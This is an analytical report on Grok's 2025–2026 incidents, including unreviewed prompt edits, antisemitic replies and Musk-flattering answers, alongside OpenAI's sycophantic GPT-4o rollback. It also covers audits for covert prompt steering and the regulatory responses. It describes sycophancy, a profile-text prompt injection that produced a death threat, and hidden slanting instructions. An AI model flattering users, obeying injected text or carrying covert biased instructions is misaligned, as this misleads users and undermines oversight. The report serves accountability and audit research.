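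xAI knows how to do this, since it spent two weeks trying out Grok 4.1 on part of its traffic that November. Nothing in its account of July mentions a similar stage for the update, and the account reads as though the change reached every thread at once. The hour was a poor choice too. At 11 p.m. in California most of the engineers who could have recognised the problem were presumably about to go to bed, while people in Europe were waking up and starting to tag the bot.

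Companies have a reason not to put every prompt edit through a slow rollout, because they also use prompts to repair a bot quickly. xAI made at least four published edits to Grok's prompts between 6 and 15 July, some to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions or its own surname. In the note that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it was "actively monitoring" and would adjust further as needed. A two-week trial for each of those edits would have left the faults in place in the meantime. A sensible rule might let staff remove an instruction or restore an older prompt at once, but require a trial before adding anything new. Even that rule would have slowed some of the July repairs, because they added lines.

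### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

xAI was not the only company to release a bad change that spring. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter.

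OpenAI had put this update through far more checks than xAI has described for any prompt edit. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review OpenAI published a week after the release, reports that automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good. In an A/B test, where a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no data to weigh against the good results. The company launched the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

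Users tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so flattery counted as success in OpenAI's A/B test, and a larger trial would not have fixed this. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the model's training. It thought that this and several other changes had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

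OpenAI's case is more like Grok's July incident than those of February or May, because people with authority approved the change and nobody evaded any controls. It did less harm than the July incident but took longer to undo, because the change was in the model's weights. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, then began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's users therefore had the bad version for longer than Grok's users had the July instructions.

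xAI printed the revived instructions and identified the lines it blamed, which is more exact than OpenAI's "early assessment" of its own training. But OpenAI described how it decides to release a model, what warning it had received and why it went ahead. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. xAI has published nothing comparable about who approved the July update or what tests it passed.

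OpenAI also promised changes to address the cause it had found. It would treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression, and would add tests for sycophancy. It might also let volunteers try some versions early. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and xAI's July update, which appeared to be routine maintenance, illustrates this better than OpenAI's own case.

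### Monitoring and rollback

The July update was the first public test of xAI's promise to monitor Grok around the clock, and the result was poor. Polish users noticed the change while it was still night in California, yet the bot kept posting until the afternoon. Perhaps the new monitoring team did not yet exist, or it saw the overnight replies and did not think them serious enough to wake anyone. A monitoring team adds little if it cannot switch the bot off or does not know when it should.

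Automated monitoring could have helped. Scoring every reply for hostility with a classifier takes little compute compared with generating the reply, and staff could watch the share of replies flagged without having to trust the score for any single post. If that share is normally 0.09% and rises to 0.5%, then at 13,000 replies an hour the number flagged goes from about 12 to 65, far more than chance would explain. The classifier would miss some hostile replies, but it should easily catch obscene abuse and praise of Hitler by name.

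xAI disabled the bot instead of rolling back the update, which suggests that staff did not know what to roll back. They seem to have been searching in the wrong place, since the line they deleted from the published prompt that day was not one that xAI later blamed. With a single record of the past day's changes to code, search settings and prompts, they would have found Monday night's update. xAI said in its apology that it had since removed the old code and restructured the system.

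### What xAI's safety framework and model cards cover

xAI's main safety document is its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, whose latest version took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) lists system prompts there as one of three kinds of safeguard, along with safety training and filters, and describes them as "high-priority instructions" that enforce its refusal policy. It sets no rule for who may edit those instructions, how colleagues should review an edit, or whether the public will see it.

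Some of the general rules could apply to prompt edits. The framework provides for new evaluations when xAI releases an updated model, after a serious incident, or when xAI has reason to think the risks have materially changed. A prompt edit could meet the last condition, but only if someone already suspected that it mattered. xAI also lists insiders as a threat and says it gives staff only the access they need. The specific measures mostly cover theft of the weights and protection of users' data. xAI may also have strict control of the prompt file, but a reader can't tell from the framework whether it does.

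The framework's scope explains part of the gap. It mainly covers catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The filters it describes check questions about weapons of mass destruction. Praise for Hitler from a bot over one afternoon does not obviously fall within that scope, although an instruction to push one political claim into hundreds of thousands of conversations could count as manipulation. The framework's approach to incidents is closer to what happened in 2025. xAI says that it monitors public comments on X, may shut a system down entirely, and may carry out a post-mortem. It did the last two in July, so the framework mostly describes existing practice, and the word "may" means that the company has not committed to doing either again.

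xAI's own results show why prompt edits deserve more attention. Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) that the model came out in July with no system card, the safety report that leading companies normally publish with a new model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed six weeks after the launch. According to the card, Grok 4 refused "far more harmful requests" when its system prompt contained the refusal policy. If adding text to the prompt can make a model that much safer, deleting the text can make it that much less safe, and the deletion takes seconds.

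AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised the August 2025 version for relying partly on a system prompt that told models not to mislead users. It preferred plans that try to catch a misaligned model in the act or audit models for misalignment. The events of May suggest a simpler objection, that anyone who can edit the prompt can remove the safeguard.

One improvement in later cards, including xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), was that the company tested the model with its production system prompt, the one included in real users' conversations. The results therefore describe the model and the prompt together. They go out of date when either changes, and xAI has not committed to repeating the tests after a prompt edit.

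SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August under the company's new name, again presents the prompt as one layer of protection, which steers the model "toward honesty and truth-seeking". The card says its tests of behaviour cover neutrality, among other things, but the two it reports measure whether the model lies under pressure and whether it abandons a correct answer when a user confidently states a wrong one. Grok 4.6 failed in 1.90% and 0.04% of cases respectively. Neither test would detect a model that volunteers a claim about South Africa, or one that flatters its owner. The card also does not describe the bot on X, because the company planned to bring Grok 4.6 there later. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), SpaceXAI's launch announcement that September, advertises "an entirely new safeguard stack" but does not mention how the company controls changes to prompts.

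### Whether the promises held

No rogue edit to Grok's prompt has become public since May 2025, so xAI may have kept its promise to prevent unreviewed edits. This is weak evidence, because the May edit was discovered only because it also affected answers unrelated to South Africa. Had it applied only to questions about South Africa, users would have seen slanted answers on a subject where they half expected them. Many would have blamed the training data or Musk's known opinions, and there might have been no investigation. A competent insider could have made a narrower edit of this kind at any time since without it being noticed.

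In November 2025, within days of the announcement of Grok 4.1, the bot began to praise Musk absurdly. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, citing Futurism, reports that Grok called him more brilliant than Isaac Newton and a better role model than Jesus Christ. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" by users. Leading questions can produce a silly comparison, but they don't explain why the answers favoured one man so reliably. xAI has not published a cause, so it could have been the new weights, a prompt edit or something the bot found in its searches. If it was the weights, the two-week trial missed the problem. That trial measured which answers people preferred, and a similar measure misled OpenAI in April.

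Whatever the cause, xAI had special reason to look for this fault. Its engineers had spent part of July stopping Grok 4 from consulting Musk's opinions, so it would have been obvious to add a few dozen test questions comparing him with other people. Either xAI had no such test, or it had one and released the model anyway.

On Tuesday 11 August 2026, users got the bot to repeat text from their own X profiles. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reported that the resulting posts included a baseless accusation that Musk had committed a serious crime and a call for his assassination. When users asked why, Grok attributed the posts to a "prompt injection", which is text in the context that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. Grok's explanations of its own behaviour are poor evidence, but this one agrees with what reporters saw.

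The weakness was that strangers' text could steer a public account. This could happen without any employee evading review, even if the published prompt was complete and correct. xAI already knew about the general problem. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) said that it continually tested its models against prompt injection, and the Grok 4 card had reported how often such attacks succeeded. Those tests covered attempts to make a model do things like send email or leak private data, which is a different kind of failure from copying an insult into a public reply.

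After the Hitler posts, xAI said it was acting to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Thirteen months later, Grok published a death threat against xAI's owner. A filter on finished replies should have been able to stop at least the call for an assassination, since it named a real person and needed no context to understand.

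## What outsiders could check: published prompts and independent audits

People outside xAI can check whether someone is steering Grok by reading its instructions, if the company publishes them, or by asking it the same questions repeatedly and seeing whether the answers change. Reading works best for an instruction that rarely affects the answers. In February 2025, users found the line protecting Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt, which Fortune (2025) described as open for users to review. A general test of Grok's politics would probably have missed that line. But reading the prompt can't reveal a change to the model's weights, which outsiders can detect only from its answers.

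### The grok-prompts repository

xAI opened its grok-prompts repository on GitHub in mid-May 2025, as it had promised after the South Africa replies. GitHub keeps every version of a file and marks the lines that differ from one version to the next. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry, lists templates for the main chat assistant, for summaries of its deep searches and for a feature called "Grok Explain". Besides the line about being extremely skeptical, the bot's early prompt told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. By October 2025 GitHub users had made 358 copies of the repository, so xAI could hardly have rewritten an old version without somebody being able to show it.

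The repository worked fairly well for deliberate edits. Reporters were writing about the "politically incorrect" line within a day of its publication on 6 July, and readers could then watch xAI refine it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior* quotes a later version that required politically incorrect claims to have "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". That version also told Grok to assume that X users' views were biased, while the earlier one had mentioned only the media.

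Willison found that the lines xAI blamed for the July replies had never appeared in the repository. It held copies of the prompt templates, but the old instructions came from another part of the software. Even if the copies were accurate, readers were missing part of the text given to the model.

### DiResta's case for publishing prompts

In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, published two days after the May incident, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta argued for publishing prompts. She compared Grok's fixation on South Africa with the behavior of Google's Gemini image generator in early 2024. Gemini had drawn Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers, even for users who asked for white Founding Fathers, because something between the request and the picture was adding diversity. DiResta thought Musk's company was now doing what he had attacked Google for.

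She wanted companies to make the values in their chatbots visible, because people can trust these systems only if they believe that owners aren't quietly adjusting them on a whim. She considers removing those values neither possible nor desirable, and did not ask for it. She proposed that companies publish system prompts with their version history, disclose when they have manually changed a model's behaviour in response to the news, a regulator or an executive, and keep audit trails for what their models write.

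xAI announced the repository just as she was finishing the piece. She added that it might be a good thing, or might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". The July incident was a fair test of that worry, and xAI did not stop publishing. It posted its fixes for Grok 4 on GitHub within days. But the repository covers only the first of her proposals. If xAI changes Grok through training because Musk dislikes an answer, nothing obliges the company to announce it.

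xAI has also been less open about Grokipedia, the machine-written encyclopedia it launched in October 2025. Outsiders had to discover for themselves that the site had stopped reviewing edits, as DiResta and Robertson (2026) describe in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*.

### What would prove which instructions are running

A hand-updated copy of the prompt is accurate only if an employee remembers to post each new version, posts all of it, and posts the text the servers actually use. If the published prompt looks harmless while the bot behaves strangely, a reader can't tell which of these steps failed, or whether the prompt is involved at all.

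Willison called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job" and urged xAI to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This would prevent delays and forgotten updates, but it would not have exposed the July instructions if the software had published only the prompt file. The software would have to publish all the company's instructions as the model receives them, including any text added by templates and old code, while leaving out users' private information.

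A signed log would make it harder to cheat. The software would compute a hash of each set of instructions, which is a short code that changes if even one character of the text does. It would add the hash, the time and the company's digital signature to a public list that nobody can edit afterwards, and print the hash with every reply. Anyone who later obtained the instructions, perhaps through a leak or a lawsuit, could recompute the hash and check whether that text was in use when a reply was written. Such a log would have let outsiders check Tufekci's version of the May instruction.

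A dishonest operator could still log one prompt and run another. To catch this, an inspector with access to the servers would have to arrive unannounced and compare the logged prompt with the one given to the model. The inspector would need xAI's agreement or the legal power to demand access.

Users sometimes try to check a chatbot's instructions by asking it to print them, but the results can be hard to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous user asked Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, for its system prompt and got "Unable to show system prompt". It looked as though xAI had begun hiding its prompts, but another user showed that the website might be failing to display certain formatting marks. Willison added a third possibility, that Grok 4 Heavy was searching the web and printing the ordinary Grok 4 prompt it found there. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell which explanation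 was right.

### Is the repository still current?

It is uncertain whether the prompts in xAI's repository match those Grok uses in late 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the big AI companies in November 2025, and its *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. The repository was still public in May 2026, yet in April Willison had called Anthropic "the only major AI lab" that publishes the prompts of its chat products. He had written about xAI's repository the summer before, so he may have stopped counting it or overlooked it. The date of the latest edit on GitHub wouldn't show whether the repository is current, since a prompt can stay the same for months or go out of date in an hour.

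In July 2026 xAI also released the code of Grok Build, its coding assistant, including the prompts. Willison noted that xAI published everything all at once, so readers can see the current instructions but not how they developed.

Anthropic's archive of prompts goes back to July 2024, and the company has committed to logging changes. Willison turned the archive into a series of dated files so that he could compare the prompts for two successive versions of Claude line by line. But the published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and they don't apply when developers use the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

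According to the November comparison, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading chat products. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek release model weights, so anyone who hosts one of their models can write its prompt. But the Future of Life Institute found in its July edition that neither company disclosed the prompt of its own service. The public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, does contain instructions, including one never to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

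xAI has been more open than most of its competitors, and nobody could have traced a similar fault in ChatGPT through published prompts.

### The New York Times test

In early September 2025 The New York Times published an analysis of how Grok's politics had changed since May. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, they put the questions to Grok through its API with the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. The reporters could recreate old versions of Grok this way only because xAI had published the old prompts.

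Two of the questions show how far an answer could move:

| Date of the prompt | Instructions at that point | Question | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | The prompt in use after the South Africa edit | Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | None, for lack of "neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | New line allowing "politically incorrect" claims | The same | The left, according to "data and analysis" |
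| 8 July | That line withdrawn | How many genders are there? | "potentially infinite" |
| 11 July | New line against blindly trusting mainstream media | The same | Two; the other view was "subjective fluff" |

By 11 July Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mostly those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and that the company reversed this within days.

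The count by itself is weak evidence of a general move to the right. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, for example, a split at least that favourable to the right would occur about 16% of the time even if each answer were equally likely to move either way. The division by subject and the timing of the shifts are more informative. Whoever wrote the new instructions presumably didn't intend to make Grok more liberal about abortion, so the result also suggests that xAI could change Grok's politics but couldn't control the direction very well.

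The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. That conclusion is reasonable for the prompt edits as a whole but too strong for any single answer, because a third of the answers went the other way.

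Replaying a prompt is a good way to isolate its effect if the reporters used the same model throughout. But it leaves out the threads in which the public bot usually replies, and it can't include unpublished instructions.

One well-known change in Grok's answers is harder to attribute. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his (WBUR, 2025). A prompt edit is the obvious explanation, but Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions in its first week, so his public complaint could have influenced later answers without one.

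### Detecting a change without seeing the prompt

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a method that uses only a chatbot's answers. Levin and colleagues had originally designed it to detect companies using someone else's prompt without permission.

The auditor asks a handful of questions on a sensitive topic, repeats each several times and saves the answers. Later the auditor does the same again. A separate language model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor averages the embeddings in each batch, which gives *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, and measures how closely the averages point in the same direction:

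*S* = cos(*μ*₁, *μ*₂).

Some difference is normal because a chatbot words its answers differently each time. To find out how much, the auditor pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes *S*, repeating this many times. The *p*-value is the share of these random splits in which the groups differ at least as much as the real batches did. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

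In 50 comparisons with Grok 4, the method detected all 37 cases where the second batch came from an altered prompt and raised no false alarm in the 13 where the prompt was the same. Kröger and Barkett wrote the altered prompt themselves by giving xAI's published text a conservative Christian outlook. They would have liked to use a real case, but xAI never published the May instruction. All 37 detections therefore concern a single, fairly heavy edit.

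A test with other models comes closer to covert steering. The researchers prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt a particular conspiracy theory without mentioning it, then asked only general political questions. The method was right at least 98% of the time. But those prompts gave the models a whole outlook, which can affect answers on many subjects. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would not change the answers to general questions, so an auditor who didn't ask about South Africa would miss it.

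False alarms would be a nuisance in daily use. At a threshold of 0.05, an auditor who tests one topic every day should expect about 18 a year even if the operator changes nothing. A stricter threshold reduces them but makes small edits easier to miss. The method can also react to a corrected typo in the prompt, and someone still has to read the answers to see whether they moved left, moved right or merely became shorter.

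### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on who is asking, which the Times test did not. Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' models. In most of them, the simulated user revealed a political view in small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored the replies, and Timoneda checked a sample against a human's scores.

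Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026, stood out from the other models on climate change. Its answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user revealed no views, but 6.78 when the user was a strong skeptic. Roughly a quarter of its answers to skeptics took their side outright. It condemned Nazism every time, even to a sympathetic user, and was as firm as any of the other models. That is somewhat reassuring, but a private conversation with one polite sympathiser is a much easier test than the threads of July 2025.

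Timoneda had put the same abortion script to Grok 3 in February 2026. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, with answers averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, giving strong conservatives 0.83, but it had stopped accommodating liberals, giving strong liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7.

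An ordinary bias score would have hidden this. Both models usually declined to take a position, and if each refusal counts as a neutral 5, their averages are 5.10 and 4.72. The larger figures should be read with caution because they rest on the minority of answers in which a model took a side. Grok 3 took a side with strong conservatives in only two of 150 answers.

The audit and the Times test both used the API. According to xAI, the May and July changes affected only the reply bot, so an auditor using the API during either incident would have found nothing wrong with Grok while the public account was posting about farm murders or praising Hitler. API access also doesn't guarantee a model free of the company's own instructions. Willison found in August 2025 that GPT-5 could give the current date even when he supplied the system prompt himself, so OpenAI was evidently adding instructions.

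To audit the reply bot, researchers have to tag it on X thousands of times. In the autumn of 2025 it failed to reply to more than a third of tags. Other people can also join the threads, and xAI could easily recognise accounts that keep asking the same questions.

### Crude and gradual steering

Ordinary users noticed the May and July changes within hours, without any special method. A paragraph about South Africa in reply to a baseball question is strange even to someone who never saw Grok's earlier answers.

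A gradual shift is visible only in comparison with earlier answers, and each new answer may look quite reasonable. Users did complain of a rightward tilt in early July, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, but a few screenshots can't separate a real shift from chance. Suppose that an edit raises the share of right-leaning answers from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual threshold, an auditor needs about

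*n* = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600

answers before the edit and another 1,600 after it. With 50 answers in each batch, the shift would have to be about 28 percentage points. A user who asks Grok a few questions a week has no chance of noticing a change of five points, although at 310,000 replies a day it could affect thousands of answers. The Times analysis came out about seven weeks after the last of the prompts it examined.

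This gives an operator who wants to influence opinion a good reason to do it slowly.

Even a well-designed audit can show only that the answers changed, not who changed them or whether the change was ordered or accidental. Timoneda points out that the change between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 fits Musk's stated aims but could also be a side effect of other training decisions.

A shift also doesn't prove bias, because the earlier answers may have been the slanted ones. Timoneda cites research that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of a popular political quiz, and a model that starts there could move right and end up closer to the centre. An auditor needs some standard besides the old answers to call a change biased. For factual questions, that standard can be the facts. Grok's July answer about political violence was worse than its June answer because it was wrong, not because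 it was conservative. No such standard exists for abortion, but an auditor can still check whether the model treats both sides alike. Grok 3 did, by flattering both, but Grok 4.3 did not.

All of these comparisons need a record of the earlier answers. Timoneda could compare the two releases only because the February conversations had been saved, since Grok 3 can no longer be queried. For the same reason, outsiders can't run the July 2025 instructions on Grok 3, which was the model in use that day according to Grok's own output.

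## What regulators, courts and customers did

Auditors can show that Grok's answers have changed, but they can't make xAI explain why or withdraw an instruction. Courts and regulators can sometimes do both, and customers can refuse to pay. These are the last controls left when an operator's staff can't refuse the owner's orders.

No regulator, court or customer stopped Grok's July replies. xAI had already switched off the bot's text answers when the Polish and Turkish authorities acted on 9 July, so official pressure could only affect what the company did next.

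### Turkey's two orders

On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, blocked access to some of Grok's posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) says that no country had officially censored the chatbot before. Ankara's chief prosecutor also opened an investigation. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities relied on laws against insulting President Erdoğan, modern Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, a rights group, notes that such insults can carry up to four years in prison.

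The Turkish news site Bianet described a nationwide ban on Grok, while Reuters reported that the court had blocked some content. Reuters's account is probably right, because a Turkish expert in internet law put the number of blocked posts at about 50, and people in Turkey could still open the @grok account two months later. The order hid those posts from Turkish readers but did not change the bot's instructions. Researchers measured Grok's output that autumn at a rate equal to 50 replies about every 14 seconds.

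A second order covered the whole @grok account and was based on Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which lets Turkish courts restrict content to protect national security and public order. IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* dates the first report of the order to 11 September. The report came from a group that tracks internet bans and didn't name the court. X had not carried out the order when Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* was published, and it isn't clear whether X ever did.

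The Turkish case also shows that outside pressure doesn't always protect users. If xAI had responded by secretly telling Grok never to criticise Erdoğan, it would have slanted the bot's answers on a political subject, much as the May edit did, but to satisfy a government.

### Poland's complaint and the European Commission

Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European Commission on the same day as the first Turkish order. He asked it to investigate a possible breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and to prevent further abuses of EU citizens' rights. Reports differ on the grounds for the complaint. Musk Watch mentions Grok's remarks about Prime Minister Tusk, while Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* ties the letter to the antisemitic posts. Euronews (2025) ties it to replies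 doubting the Holocaust's death toll. It dates those replies to that Tuesday, but the wording it quotes comes from the May reply.

The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that X's duty to assess risks covered Grok. The following Monday the Commission called in xAI's representatives for a technical meeting, as Kolodny reported for CNBC in *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*.

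The Commission's next known step was a formal request to X for information about Grok, sent on 19 September, ten weeks after the Polish letter. Some of the questions concerned the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission statement reprinted by IT-Online. X's answers are not public. That December the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for other faults: deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising, and giving researchers too little access to data. The lack of data access matters to anyone who wants to audit the reply bot. X is contesting the fine in court, and the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

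The larger cases over Grok's sexualised images of real people, which began in December 2025, are separate, but they seem to have prompted the formal investigation that Poland had wanted. The Commission opened it on 26 January 2026, more than six months after Gawkowski's letter. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of putting Grok on the platform and sent the Commission a risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The announcement gives images as its example of illegal content, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said her staff were also analysing other risks from Grok (Euronews, 2026), so the case could still cover extremist text.

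The DSA was written mainly to deal with what users post, so it is unclear how far it covers what a platform's own software writes. Its duties apply to a platform and its "related systems", a term the law doesn't define. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) argues that Grok may well be one, because it is built into X and one company owned both. If so, X's duty to reduce risks would extend to the chatbot and the model behind it, and could include testing and adapting them. A requirement to test would address the main failure of July, when nobody seems to have tried the updated bot on hostile threads.

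X has acted as though the duty did not apply. None of its three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a potential risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She concludes that every version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system and should have been covered in those reports. The Commission had still not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December 2026, nearly 17 months after Poland complained, and nobody has ruled on whether X broke the law by letting the July replies happen.

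### The French investigation

Holocaust denial is a crime in France, so prosecutors there had a more direct legal basis than the Commission. They acted after a November 2025 reply in which Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection", a common claim among Holocaust deniers. The post drew a million views, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*.

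The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section had begun investigating X earlier that year over suspected manipulation of its algorithm. It added Grok's replies about the Holocaust to that case and said it would analyse how the AI worked. X has called the investigation "politically motivated", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

As in May, the bot seemed normal by the time reporters tested it, and its answers about Auschwitz were accurate when the Associated Press checked that Friday. Grok wrote that its earlier reply was wrong and had been deleted, but X gave no explanation. The reply had got past the safeguards four months after xAI said it was acting to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. Regnier called the output "appalling" and said that the Commission was in touch with X (Foo, 2025, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*).

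In January 2026 the French prosecutors widened their investigation to include the sexualised images, and in February investigators searched X's Paris offices, as DW reported. Musk did not appear when they summoned him for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, xAI and two related companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Under French law, this step makes someone an official suspect but does not always lead to a trial. If the person does not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect.

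The judges had apparently not taken that step with Musk by late August. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported then that the head of the cybercrime section was still calling for it in a book due out in September. Even a decision against Musk might reveal little about the Auschwitz reply, because the case also covers the images, the algorithm and X's handling of data. But French judges can order searches and summon witnesses, so they have a better chance than any outside auditor of learning what instructions the bot had that week.

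### What the US government bought

The US government was a potential customer for Grok, so it could decline to buy the product without having to prove a breach of law.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, may have dropped Grok for a few weeks. It had been close to a deal with xAI before the July incident. According to Futurism, an employee told WIRED that managers were still asking "Where are we on Grok?" a week after the "MechaHitler" posts, and that staff wondered whether those managers read newspapers. Shortly before the planned announcement, staff received an order to remove Grok from the offering.

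Nobody has given an official reason. Two employees believed that the posts were the cause, which is weaker evidence than a manager telling them so. The GSA did not address the posts in its reply, which FedScoop printed. It said that it applied the same checks to every company and that the pace of approval depended on each provider's "readiness" and on the agency's own standards.

On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's "MechaHitler" replies and two days after xAI's apology, xAI announced a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The department told Fortune (2025) that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies that had received such contracts. Procurement takes months, so officials had presumably chosen xAI before July. The posts did not make them stop, but the timing doesn't show that they considered the posts and dismissed them.

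Lawmakers raised objections with both xAI and its customer, the Defense Department. The July letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office went to Musk, and in September Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the department. According to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (Office of Sen. Warren, 2025), she cited Grok's antisemitic posts and reports that xAI was a late addition the department had not considered before March 2025. She asked how xAI's contract differed from the others and "who will be held accountable for any program failures related to Grok". The department does not appear to have published an answer.

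The GSA reached a new agreement with xAI within weeks, so if the July posts did end the first arrangement, they caused only a short delay. The September agreement made Grok available across federal agencies, at the lowest price and for the longest term of any deal in the same programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports that, according to an official, the agency's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the guidelines. Grok has since entered classified use too.

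The GSA's test was a reasonable answer to the objection that the model was bigoted, but not to the objection that xAI couldn't control its own instructions, because a test covers only the model and prompt tested. According to xAI, the May and July faults affected only the public bot, so neither would have reached a government office. The February instruction protecting Musk and Trump is a more worrying precedent for a government customer because it was in the private chatbot. Strangers on X saw the July replies within hours. Far fewer people could notice a narrow instruction slipped into a version that only officials use, and in classified work they couldn't post a screenshot.

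A customer with a large contract could guard against this by insisting on approving every change to the prompt, or by running the model on its own servers with its own instructions. The department may have done either, but the terms of its contract are not public.

In May 2026 xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed to let the Commerce Department test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before release, so these tests can't catch prompt edits made after release either.

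### Whether xAI would have to report a repeat

xAI disclosed the May edit because users had already exposed it. A rule that obliged companies to report such changes would matter most for the edits that users don't notice. Four sets of rules or commitments could now apply, and the first three are binding:

| | An unauthorised prompt edit | A burst of hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if it leads to a "serious incident" | Arguably |
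| EU Digital Services Act | No | Generally no, though X must assess the risk |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| White House Accord | Not to anyone outside the company | Not to anyone outside the company |

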